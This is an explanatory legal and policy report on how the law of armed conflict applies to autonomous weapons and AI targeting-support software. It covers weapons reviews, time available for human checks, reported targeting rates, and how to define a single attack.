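# Legal review of autonomous weapons that act faster than people can check

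## What the law requires before an attack and before a new weapon

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how armed forces may fight. Most of its written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. More than 170 states have joined the treaty, but the United States and Israel have not. Its rules depend on commanders to judge attacks before launching them, on military lawyers to advise those commanders, and on governments to check the legality of new weapons before their forces use them.

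Weapons that pick their own targets, and software that picks targets for people to approve, make these jobs harder, mainly because they work so fast. The law still covers both. In September 2026, after three years of meetings, a group of government experts adopted a consensus report on autonomous weapons. The group's chair told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the experts had agreed, among other points, that the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons. Russia, which opposes new restrictions, told the same meeting that existing law applies in full. It is still unclear how people can carry out duties that the law's drafters wrote for slower wars.

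### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. An engagement is one use of force by a weapon against one target. The definition of an autonomous weapon follows American policy, set out in the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) take the American wording as the standard view and find much the same idea at Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict.

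The ICRC writes in its June 2026 paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* that the user of such a weapon will probably not know who or what it will strike, or when and where. This is truer of a drone searching a district than of a missile interceptor, whose crew have a fairly good idea of what it will shoot at. But in both cases, the person who switches the weapon on does so before anyone knows the particular target.

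The definition does not require artificial intelligence. Lundgren and Wood note that landmines, missile interceptors and missiles that home in on radar signals all qualify, and some of these are decades old. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli drone that could find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s. Lundgren and Wood think a category this broad is not very useful in debate unless people add terms to describe the particular system. The breadth is less of a problem for legal review, because a mine and a modern drone share the relevant feature that no person looks at the target between activation and strike.

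In December 2025, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) in Geneva described such a system as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The text that the group agreed in 2026 adds that the engagement "results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood doubt that this addition narrows the description much, because a system built only to hit objects would still qualify if, for example, it shot down a missile over a town and the debris killed people.

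A decision-support system, by contrast, is software that finds, ranks or proposes targets for a person to approve. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, distinguishes these systems from decision-making systems, which can make and carry out a decision without further human input, though he calls the distinction rather crude. Suppose a program sifts drone video and intercepted calls and proposes a house as a likely command post. If an officer accepts the proposal, a crew strikes the house with an ordinary bomb. The bomb has no autonomy, but the software has influenced which house the officer considered.

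### Human approval and human supervision

Armed forces can keep a person involved in an engagement in two main ways. Under human approval, a person must authorise each engagement. The crew of a remotely operated drone, for example, watch the video, choose the target and release the missile. Under human supervision, the weapon engages by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A missile-defence battery in automatic mode, for example, fires at incoming missiles unless its crew intervene. If the person does nothing, the weapon fires under supervision but not under approval.

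American officials and commentators usually describe a human as "in the loop" (approving), "on the loop" (supervising) or "out of the loop" (doing neither). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, places "fire and forget" missiles in the first category because an operator picks the target and the missile only guides itself there. The briefing contrasts supervised weapons with fully autonomous ones, but the directive's full definition, which Lundgren and Wood quote, counts supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon. The directive's reading is more useful to a lawyer because a supervised weapon can fire without anyone's approval.

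Which arrangement applies often depends on the user's choice rather than on the machine. According to Just Security, the Altius drone made by the American company Anduril can carry out an entire mission alone, and the company has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive described an operator who must make the final decision on each target. The same drone could therefore need an operator's approval for each target one day and only supervision the next, if its settings and orders changed.

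The scope of an operator's approval can also be uncertain. The American directive lets an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and leave the weapon to attack the group's members. A Just Security article gives the hypothetical example of a swarm of drones sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the operator's original choice still covers a lone tank that the swarm finds under some trees.

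### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The rules on targeting apply to "attacks", which Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence. Defensive weapons therefore have no general exemption from these rules.

Distinction, the basic rule in Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, is the duty to attack only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Article 51 protects civilians from attack unless, and only for as long as, they take a direct part in the fighting. It also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective and those using weapons that cannot be directed at one.

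Article 52 sets a two-part test for objects. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank will nearly always pass. A bridge may pass on the day an armoured column needs it and fail a week later, when the front has moved. Recognising a bridge is therefore not enough to show that it may be attacked, whether a person or a machine does the recognising. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat that person as one, and Article 52 creates a similar presumption for homes, schools and places of worship.

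An attack on a valid military target can still be unlawful. The proportionality rule in Article 51 bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are judged by what was expected before the attack. A commander who reasonably expected no civilian deaths does not break the rule if a family was hiding in the cellar, but one who expected a massacre for a trivial gain does, even if nobody dies. The treaty has no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage, so someone has to make a judgement. For example, attacking an ammunition truck parked beside a school might be expected to break a few windows at three in the morning, but to harm dozens of children at noon. A system that correctly classified the truck as a military objective would have met the requirement of distinction,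 but would not have established that the attack was proportionate.

Article 57 sets out precautions that put these prohibitions into practice. It requires constant care to spare civilians and places further duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, which may mean using a smaller bomb or attacking at a different hour. They must not launch an attack they expect to be disproportionate. Where several targets would bring a similar military advantage, they must choose the one whose attack endangers civilians least. Attackers must also give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it.

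Much depends on the word "feasible", which the article does not define. Several states declared when they joined the treaty that they understand it to mean practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time. Those circumstances include a shortage of time. A patrol under fire can verify less than a staff that has watched a building for a week, so the law requires less of it.

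Article 57 applies to the officers who prepare an attack and the commander who orders it. A weapon cannot have legal duties, so the planners keep their obligations even when software does part of the planning. Lawyers and governments disagree about whether those obligations require a human to decide on every engagement.

After the decision to attack, Article 57 still requires attackers to cancel or suspend the attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The drafters did not specify who must do this. The duty is easy to assign when a pilot sees a bus pull up beside the target, but applying it to a weapon that flies out of contact first requires working out to whom anything could become apparent.

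### Legal advisers and weapons reviews

Commanders are not expected to be experts in this law. Article 82 obliges states to have legal advisers whom commanders "at the appropriate level" can consult when the need arises, including on how to teach the law to the troops. The article does not require a lawyer to review every strike, and the treaty gives advisers no veto. The commander can reject their advice and remains responsible for the attack either way.

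Article 36 covers the weapon itself, well before any particular attack. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare has an "obligation to determine whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited". Lawyers call this a weapons review. Buchan describes it as a gatekeeper and notes that Article 36 is one of the few rules in this body of law that apply in peacetime as well as in war.

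The words "some or all" mean that a state must keep a weapon off the battlefield if every use would be illegal, but can field it with conditions if only some uses would be. For instance, the state could allow the weapon at sea and forbid it in towns. Reviewers must also check the weapon against any international law outside the Protocol that binds their state. The article doesn't set out a review procedure or define its key terms, so states still argue about what counts as a "weapon" and when one is "new".

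A weapons review cannot replace a judgement about a particular attack. Reviewers may conclude that forces can lawfully use a certain missile against vehicles on open ground, but they cannot know whether the target in a later attack will be an ammunition truck near a school.

### States outside the treaty

Some of these rules also bind states that never joined Additional Protocol I, because they belong to customary law, which arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law obliges them. Distinction, proportionality and the central precautions are customary, as both the United States and Israel accept. The details are less settled. American lawyers long resisted the presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt, until the Pentagon revised its law-of-war manual in July 2023 and told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information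 indicates otherwise. A large 2005 ICRC study of customary law lists the duty to provide legal advisers as custom too. Whether Article 36 is custom is disputed. The United States reviews its new weapons as a matter of policy but denies that custom requires it to.

### Three speeds

Speed puts pressure on these checks at different points, and it helps to give each its own unit.

Seconds per engagement is the time between a weapon detecting a target and using force. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers three kilometres in ten seconds, and a crew defending against it must do everything in about that time. The person who approves or supervises the engagement therefore has little time to check it, which makes it harder to meet the duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

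Targets per day is the rate at which a headquarters, using decision-support systems, proposes targets for attack. Each decision may allow minutes or hours, but the decisions accumulate. This strains the planners and commanders who must verify each target and weigh the expected harm, and the legal advisers they consult. American planners expect the pace to rise. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried in June 2026, describes a targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April but did not publish. According to the doctrine, AI will "increase the tempo of operations" and shorten the path from sensor to shooter, and future systems may be ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not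 select or strike targets autonomously.

The number of software updates per month measures how quickly a weapon changes after its weapons review, and frequent updates strain that review. An update can alter what the weapon recognises as a target while the casing and warhead stay the same. Lawyers call a modification a material change if it is large enough to make a reviewed weapon count as new. Under a comparable test in the US Department of Defense directive, an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms "substantially differ" from the approved ones. According to the Congressional Research Service, a system must also be tested again if the way it operates changes, including through machine learning.

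The Pentagon is trying to write software and review weapons faster. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance, in force since September 2026, that promotes AI-assisted programming for its speed but requires a human to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises a memorandum from the same month that calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons to be completed within 10 days of the reviewers receiving the information they need.

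## Working out how much time a human reviewer has

Simple arithmetic gives the time a person has to check a single engagement, or each target when many arrive in a day. The result shows when there is too little time for a careful check, but not how well anyone uses the time they have.

### A single engagement

Consider a ship's crew facing an incoming missile. Their sensors first pick it up at the detection range. An interceptor has to destroy it before it reaches the last safe intercept range, because any closer in, the wreckage or the warhead could still damage the ship. The distance between these ranges, divided by the missile's speed, is the total time for the defence. Some of that time goes on processing, while the system tracks the object and works out what it is. The interceptor also needs time to fly out. A person gets whatever remains:

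time left = (detection range − last safe intercept range) ÷ target speed − processing time − interceptor flight time

Suppose the crew detect the missile at 20 km, the last safe intercept is at 2 km, processing takes 10 seconds and the interceptor flies for 2.5 seconds. The missile has 18 km to cover. At 300 metres a second, slightly below the speed of sound, it needs 60 seconds, which leaves 47.5 seconds for a decision. At 900 metres a second it needs 20 seconds, which leaves 7.5 seconds. Tripling the speed cuts the decision time by about 84%, because processing and interceptor flight still take 12.5 seconds. At 1,440 metres a second, no time is left for a decision.

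The formula works for other threats too. Suppose a small drone flies at 20 metres a second, a mortar round averages 200 metres a second, and a gun firing at either needs 10 seconds for processing and one second for its projectile to reach the target. Real drones and mortars vary a lot around these approximate figures.

| Threat | Detected at | Last safe intercept | Speed | Processing and flight | Time left |
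|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | 20 km | 2 km | 300 m/s | 12.5 s | 47.5 s |
| Faster missile | 20 km | 2 km | 900 m/s | 12.5 s | 7.5 s |
| Small drone, seen early | 2 km | 200 m | 20 m/s | 11 s | 79 s |
| Small drone, seen late | 500 m | 200 m | 20 m/s | 11 s | 4 s |
| Mortar round | 4 km | 500 m | 200 m/s | 11 s | 6.5 s |

A slow drone that comes out from behind a row of trees can leave the crew less time than a supersonic missile over open water. Better sensors help most against slow threats. Spotting the drone 100 metres further out gives the crew five more seconds, while gaining five seconds against the missile would take another 4.5 km of detection range.

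These figures are upper limits. If three of the slower missiles arrive together and one officer checks them in turn, the officer has less than 16 seconds for each. An officer who approves each shot can use all of the time left, but a supervisor has far less if the weapon fires as soon as it has classified the missile, unless the designers build in a delay.

AI could shorten processing time without giving people more time to think. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) makes this argument about nuclear early warning, where a missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. A very accurate system can still raise a rare false alarm or make errors that no person would make, and its reasoning may be hard to follow. Officers would need extra time to check its output, which could use up the time the software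 had saved. In the example of the faster missile, software that cut processing from 10 seconds to 4 would raise the time left from 7.5 seconds to 13.5. But if its output took eight seconds longer to check than the old system's, the crew would have two seconds less than before. Whether AI gives people more time therefore depends on how long its output takes to check, which tests could measure.

### A flow of targets

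The difficulty for air strike planners is the number of targets. If a headquarters has to check 1,000 targets in 24 hours, a new one arrives every 86 seconds on average. If each check takes one person 30 minutes, the day's targets need 500 hours of work. That would require about 21 reviewers on duty at all times, which takes 63 people working eight-hour shifts. The 30 minutes is an assumption, and ten-minute checks would need seven reviewers at a time, while two-hour checks would need 84.

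Now suppose that only ten reviewers are on duty around the clock. They can check 20 targets an hour, while almost 42 arrive. The backlog grows by nearly 22 every hour and reaches 520 after one day. A target that joins the queue at that point will wait 26 hours. After two days the backlog is 1,040, and it keeps growing as long as targets arrive faster than the reviewers can check them.

Having just enough reviewers also causes delays, because targets arrive in bursts and some checks take longer than others. Reviewers lose time whenever the queue is empty, and they have almost no spare capacity to clear the backlog after a burst. Under a standard queueing model with random arrival and checking times, the average wait would eventually reach almost three hours with 21 reviewers, compared with about two minutes with 25.

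In a real headquarters the queue can't grow forever. The commander can add reviewers, hold back strikes, drop targets from the list or accept shorter checks. Shorter checks are the easiest choice because nobody has to ask for more people or explain a delay. Ten reviewers can keep up with 1,000 targets a day if they spend 14.4 minutes on each. In press reports that Amoroso and colleagues discuss, an anonymous source described checks of about 20 seconds per target for Israel's Lavender software. At that rate, a single reviewer could get through all 1,000 in under six hours. The lack of a backlog therefore doesn't show that a headquarters has enough reviewers, because they may hardly be checking the targets.

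### Reported rates in war

The figure of 1,000 targets a day comes from the war between the United States and Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes the software involved. Maven, which the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, combines data from satellites, drones and other sources on one map, marks possible targets and ranks the weapons available to strike them. According to CSIS, the United States used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

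The pace fell after the opening day. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Al-Monitor (2026) reports a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) describes the systems as generating roughly 1,000 targets a day, which is right for the opening day but too high for the campaign as a whole. The lower rate requires fewer reviewers. If each check takes half an hour, eight reviewers on duty at all times could keep up with 340 targets a day.

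These figures all count targets struck, and none measures how much the software contributed. Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book on Maven, says in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the first-day figure came from Central Command, the US headquarters for the region. She adds that the pace "doesn't have to be because of AI". Central Command does say that AI tools have cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but gives no baseline. Opinio Juris likens the tempo to the "shock and awe" bombing of Iraq in 2003, which was also very intense and happened long before Maven.

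The boldest claim comes from Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, who said in an interview that people would remember Iran as the first large-scale combat operation that AI really drove. *The First AI-Driven War?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises the interview. Palantir sells Maven, and both the company and the Pentagon declined to tell Al-Monitor how the system had performed.

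GZERO Media (2026), again relying on Manson, reports that Maven could handle about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and 5,000 with them. CSIS traces a matching claim of a fivefold speed-up to an anonymous official in Manson's book. The reported strikes in Iran are far below 5,000 a day, so this number is best read as a claim about the software's capacity.

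Earlier figures from Ukraine are lower. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that after Russia's invasion in 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to pass possible targets to Ukrainian forces. The corps sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. The table below applies the half-hour check to each rate.

| Rate | What kind of figure it is | One target every | Reviewers constantly busy |
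|---|---|---|---|
| 267 a day, Ukraine | Record number of locations shared | 5.4 minutes | 6 |
| 340 a day, Iran | Average from a White House count | 4.2 minutes | 8 |
| 1,000 a day, Iran | Central Command's first-day count | 86 seconds | 21 |
| 5,000 a day | Reported software capacity | 17 seconds | 105 |
| 1,000 an hour | US Army goal | 3.6 seconds | 500 |

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven, reports that Army leaders hope firing units will be able to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. For a team of 20, that would allow 72 seconds of one person's time per decision.

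### What exercises have measured

The number 20 comes from Scarlet Dragon, the exercises in which the Corps tried out Maven. Probasco found that about 20 people using the software could match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An Army colonel involved in an early exercise said that decisions that might have taken five hours now took one hour, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

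The staffing result is impressive, but it doesn't measure how carefully the 20 people checked each target. Having fewer staff also limits the time available for each review. If 20 people work 12-hour shifts, only ten are on duty at once. With 1,000 targets a day, they would have an average of 14.4 minutes for each, even if they did nothing but review. An armed force that cuts staff because of this result may be removing the people it would need as reviewers.

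The US Air Force has published more detailed timings from simulated battles in Las Vegas. In the second experiment, in summer 2025, software companies built tools that matched weapons to targets. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools took less than ten seconds to make a recommendation and were about as accurate as people. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A commander who spent ten seconds on each of one company's solutions would need almost 17 hours to read them all.

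The third experiment, in September 2025, covered complete plans of action, including routes, fuel and risk. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an Air Force article, reports that people typically took about 19 minutes per plan and that 48% of their plans were workable. The machines took under a minute, and the best of them reached 97%. The gap is large, although this compares the best software with typical human performance, and the simulation could not fully include the weather.

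A follow-up in May 2026 combined several tools. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026) reports that one captain told the Air Force a task that had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour by hand now took about a fifth or a sixth of that time. This is one participant's impression, as the Air Force was still analysing the data.

These experiments measured how quickly people and machines produce options, not how long it takes to check whether the target is a military objective or whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. In the weapon-matching experiment, for instance, the targets had already been identified. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without a loss of rigour or judgement, while Manson told GZERO Media that people's ability to verify targets is eroding. The published timings can't settle this disagreement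 because they don't include those checks.

If software drafts a plan in one minute instead of 19, it frees 18 minutes of staff time. A headquarters could use that time to verify the target, which would improve review, or to strike more targets.

### Forced speed and chosen speed

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish cases where the situation forces people to work fast, as in nuclear early warning, from cases where superiors choose to impose that speed. Their example of the second is Gaza, where anonymous Israeli sources told journalists that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

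A practical test is to ask what would happen if the reviewer took ten more minutes. In missile defence, the missile would hit the ship. Armed forces accepted long ago that people may be too slow to respond to such attacks. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) notes that the US military has had air defences that can fire automatically, such as Patriot and Aegis, since the 1980s.

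A ten-minute delay usually makes no difference when the target is an ammunition factory. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that American planners normally prepare air strikes in a 72-hour cycle because they have to coordinate aircraft, crews, fuel and weapons. A half-hour check takes less than 1% of that time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI could make the cycle much shorter, but shortening it would be the attacker's decision about how to fight.

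Planners can also start checking targets before the war. Over two months, the 500 hours needed to check 1,000 targets come to about eight hours a day, so a single reviewer could almost do it. A high strike rate on the first day therefore doesn't prove that anyone rushed the review. The published counts from Iran don't separate targets prepared in advance from those found during the fighting.

But an early check can go out of date when a building changes its use, as the strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab showed on the first day of the war. Someone has to check again shortly before the strike, and that second check has to fit into the review time available that day, even if the first one took weeks.

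Many cases lie between the missile and the factory. One is counterfire, which means shooting back at enemy artillery. The Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026) contrasts a unit that responds to incoming shells with one that hunts for enemy guns before they fire. The responding unit has little time because the gun crew may soon move and fire from another position. The hunting unit can often watch for longer. The gun is a lawful target in both cases, but the unit needs to know whether the gun is still there and who else is nearby.

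Sometimes the attacker's own arrangements create the deadline. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines a targeting team whose aircraft have only minutes of fuel left when an AI system highlights one building. The time pressure is real, but it comes from the fuel supply rather than the enemy, and the commander could send another aircraft later unless the target is about to move. Talbert worries mainly that the software has already determined which options the commander considers, and that this makes the hurry more dangerous.

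### Does a fast adversary leave any choice?

Many officers would say they don't choose their tempo. Kraus reports that General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps, told Manson that "your adversaries are going to choose for you that you have to do this". According to NDTV, the revised US targeting doctrine similarly warns that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require" completely autonomous systems.

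The reasoning goes back to John Boyd, an American air force colonel who described fighting as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A side that completes the loop faster can act before its opponent has understood the previous move. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) concludes that direct human control cancels the advantage of AI's speed, and proposes that commanders delegate decisions to machines much as they do to subordinates. Modern War Institute's *Fighting for Seconds* predicts that commanders who once had time to think will have to decide in seconds. According to Breaking Defense, General Murray of the US Army expected that chances to gather people around a map and discuss whether an action is legal would be "few and far between".

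This argument is convincing when the enemy's weapon sets the deadline, because no rule or training programme can turn 7.5 seconds into half an hour. It also has some force for attacks. Aircraft are safer if the enemy's air defences are destroyed on the first day, and a mobile missile launcher that survives the morning may fire in the afternoon. Klare reports that US officials valued Maven's speed in Iran partly because it kept Iranian forces from recovering between strikes.

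Not every target is urgent. The White House count for Iran included 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 targets in the country's industrial base. Speed against the air defences may well have saved pilots' lives. The factories could not move or shoot, so a delay of a day would seldom have mattered. The enemy's speed can justify a high tempo for part of a target list, but commanders need a separate reason to hurry the rest.

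Critics of military AI and some people within the US Army reply that much of the tempo is a choice. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls on states to keep the speed and scale of these systems within people's cognitive capacities, which assumes that states can set a limit. The foreword to a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026), says that replacing military judgement with faster computation won't bring an advantage, though the monograph doesn't argue for slowness. A quick strike on the wrong building, for example, wastes a weapon as well as killing people.

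Critics can overstate this reply. A state that slows down alone may lose soldiers or give its enemy time to regroup, and a longer war can also kill more civilians. A government can still weigh these harms, and they are often small for a planned strike, but nobody can choose to slow down when a missile is 20 seconds away.

The distinction also affects which precautions count as feasible. According to the Lieber Institute article, which relies on the Pentagon's law-of-war manual, fewer precautions can be expected in reactive fire than in planned fire. The treaty has no explicit rule for a commander who created the shortage of time. Military reasons for haste are considered in judging what is feasible, so a self-imposed deadline isn't automatically unlawful. But it is a weaker excuse than an incoming missile, because a commander who orders 1,000 strikes a day with enough reviewers for 480 could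 have ordered fewer strikes or found more reviewers.

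## Deciding whether each attack needs its own human review

Additional Protocol I does not expressly require a person to approve every use of force, but many of its rules on the conduct of fighting apply to each "attack". The number of judgements required therefore depends partly on what counts as one attack and when it begins. This hardly matters for a rifle, because the soldier aims, decides and fires within moments, but hours can pass between the last human decision and a strike by an autonomous weapon.

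In this invented example, a loitering weapon circles over an area until it finds something to strike. It carries four small guided bombs, though some types dive onto their targets instead. At 14:00 a commander activates it for two hours over ten square kilometres of farmland with a village at one end. Its software looks for self-propelled howitzers, which are artillery guns on tracked vehicles. At 14:10, without anyone approving the strike, it drops three bombs on two howitzers standing side by side. At 15:40, again without approval, it drops the fourth on another howitzer two kilometres away, at the edge of the village.

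### What counts as one attack

Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence, which does not settle whether this commander launched one attack or several. In *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack*, Kwik (2024) explains that the law would rule out autonomous weapons entirely if each shot were an attack, while one judgement could cover a great deal of shooting if each activation were an attack. Kwik rejects both readings and treats engagements that are close together in time and space as a single attack.

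The Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* (2024) illustrates Kwik's method with a weapon that fires seven shots at a platoon of four tanks at noon, then six shots at four tanks guarding a city's main routes at 15:00. Counting by shots gives 13 attacks, and counting by targets gives eight. Kwik's method gives five, probably because the platoon forms one group while the other four tanks stand on separate roads.

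The ICRC offers another reading in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). It treats each target the weapon engages as a separate attack, but says that every attack begins when a person activates the weapon. It reasons that the law requires people to make the legal judgements, and that they can only do so before activation because the weapon needs no human input afterwards. It also cites the treaty rules on landmines, several of which apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

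| What counts as an attack | Attacks in the example | When someone must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Each shot | 4 | Before each bomb |
| Each target | 3 | Before the strike on each howitzer |
| Each group close in time and space (Kwik) | 2 | Before 14:10 and again before 15:40 |
| Each target, from activation (ICRC) | 3 | At 14:00, for all three |
| Each activation | 1 | At 14:00 |

At 14:00 the commander would make the judgement, knowing the area and the mission but not the targets. Judging any later requires someone who can see the target and still stop the strike. Nobody in the example has that role, so the commander would have to appoint someone or leave the judgement to the software.

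Kwik's reading suits the example well because the 90 minutes between the strikes give a person time to look again, provided the weapon can send pictures back. But what counts as close depends on context, so two careful commanders could group the same strikes differently. The ICRC's reading stops a commander from treating a whole flight as one attack, but it requires the commander to make every judgement when they know least about the targets.

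### Verifying a target that nobody has found yet

The duty to verify targets is the hardest to fit into a single judgement at activation. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides it into gathering information, assessing how reliable it is, classifying the target under the law, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one the attacker classified. At 14:00 the commander can decide that enemy howitzers are military objectives, but cannot confirm that a particular object is a howitzer rather than a combine harvester, because the weapon has not found anything yet.

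Sari argues that the law requires this last step. Article 57 refers to "the objectives to be attacked", and drafts going back to 1958 also concerned particular objectives. On appeal in the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, international judges similarly looked at who was targeted in each incident and refused to treat attacks as lawful merely because of the kind of zone in which they took place. Under the Danish and Norwegian military manuals, putting a target on an approved list does not complete the duty, because the intelligence has to be current when the attack happens.

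If nobody can finish verifying at activation, and only people may make legal judgements, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. Some scholars accept this, including Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, who argue that machines cannot exercise the discretion the law requires. But the ICRC and most states do not think all these weapons are illegal, so Sari concludes that the law must let machines do part of the verifying.

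As a possible answer, the ICRC tells commanders to make sure that every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. If only enemy warships could trigger a weapon, the commander would not need to know which warship it would hit. The ICRC therefore wants to confine these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, whose status rarely changes. This answer works for an empty stretch of sea but less well for farmland, where the commander also has to rely on the software to tell howitzers from farm machinery.

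How much the commander delegates depends on the weapon. Sari compares two Israeli examples. The Harpy matches the radar signals it picks up against a library of hostile air-defence radars, so the feature it detects is almost the same as the feature that makes the target lawful. The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb that recognises targets by their appearance. An operator normally assigns each bomb a target, but Sari imagines a version that searches for mobile air defences and artillery by itself. It would rely on learned visual features, which are only a proxy for the legal category. An object that looks like a howitzer could be a decoy or a museum piece, so the commander would need evidence of how often the software mistakes such objects for lawful targets.

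### Weighing harm when civilians move

A square area of ten square kilometres is about 3.2 kilometres across. A car at 40 kilometres an hour can cross it in under five minutes, and a family can walk across it in about 40 minutes. People standing beside the third howitzer at 15:40 might not have been in the area when the weapon was activated.

Suppose the commander expects no civilians near the first two howitzers, but thinks there is a 5% chance that 20 are sheltering beside the third. On average, that puts one civilian in danger for three guns, but if the people are there, the third strike endangers 20 civilians for one gun. Someone who treats the whole activation as one attack could work with the average. The ICRC would not allow this, because it wants each possible strike to pass the proportionality test, after allowing for changes the commander could reasonably foresee, such as people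 leaving a village during an artillery battle.

An artillery crew also fires knowing that a bus might come round the corner, so the ICRC's standard can sound stricter than the one for ordinary weapons. But the crew's shells land within a minute or so, while the loitering weapon leaves two hours for buses to arrive. The standard also covers only what is reasonably foreseeable, so it doesn't require certainty.

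An older dispute concerns how to assess military advantage. Several states, including the United Kingdom, France and Germany, say that it should be assessed for an attack as a whole rather than for its isolated parts. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that share one objective, such as destroying a network of air-defence radars. If the three howitzers form a single battery, a lawyer might weigh the harm at the village against the value of silencing the whole battery. If they just happen to be in the same area, the lawyer has to weigh the harm and advantage of each strike separately. The commander cannot decide at 14:00 which case applies without knowing which guns the weapon will find.

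Sari goes further than the ICRC and argues that the proportionality rule does not apply until someone or something has chosen a specific target. On this view, the commander still has the duty but must arrange for it to be carried out later. The weapon could send its pictures to a person, which takes time. It could assess proportionality itself, but Sari reports near-universal agreement that current AI is not good enough for that. Or it could hold fire whenever it detects possible civilian harm.

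The last option is the least technically demanding because a machine only has to detect people nearby, without judging how many deaths would be justified to destroy a howitzer. It would probably have prevented the strike at 15:40 if the civilians were standing in the open. But it would miss people inside a house, and an enemy could protect its guns by parking them in the village. Sari also notes that avoiding all damage to civilian objects is harder than avoiding people.

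### Acting on doubt

The presumption of civilian status looks easier to automate, because it sets a default for when the attacker lacks information. A designer can program the weapon to hold fire unless its confidence reaches a set level. Sari thinks this meets the rule, provided a reasonable commander would accept that level. Damian Copeland, another legal scholar, has argued that words such as "doubt" describe human thinking, so a state may conclude that only people can lawfully make these judgements.

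States have not agreed on the required level of certainty either. According to Sari, the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol calls for more information even when doubt is slight. Under the British military manual, a target gets the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial". The Norwegian manual's test is whether the target is more likely than not to be lawful, and France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". Although an officer can work with phrases like these, a programmer has to turn them into a number. A machine that applied the Norwegian wording literally could fire when it calculated a 51% chance that the target was lawful, and it would be wrong about almost half of the targets at that level.

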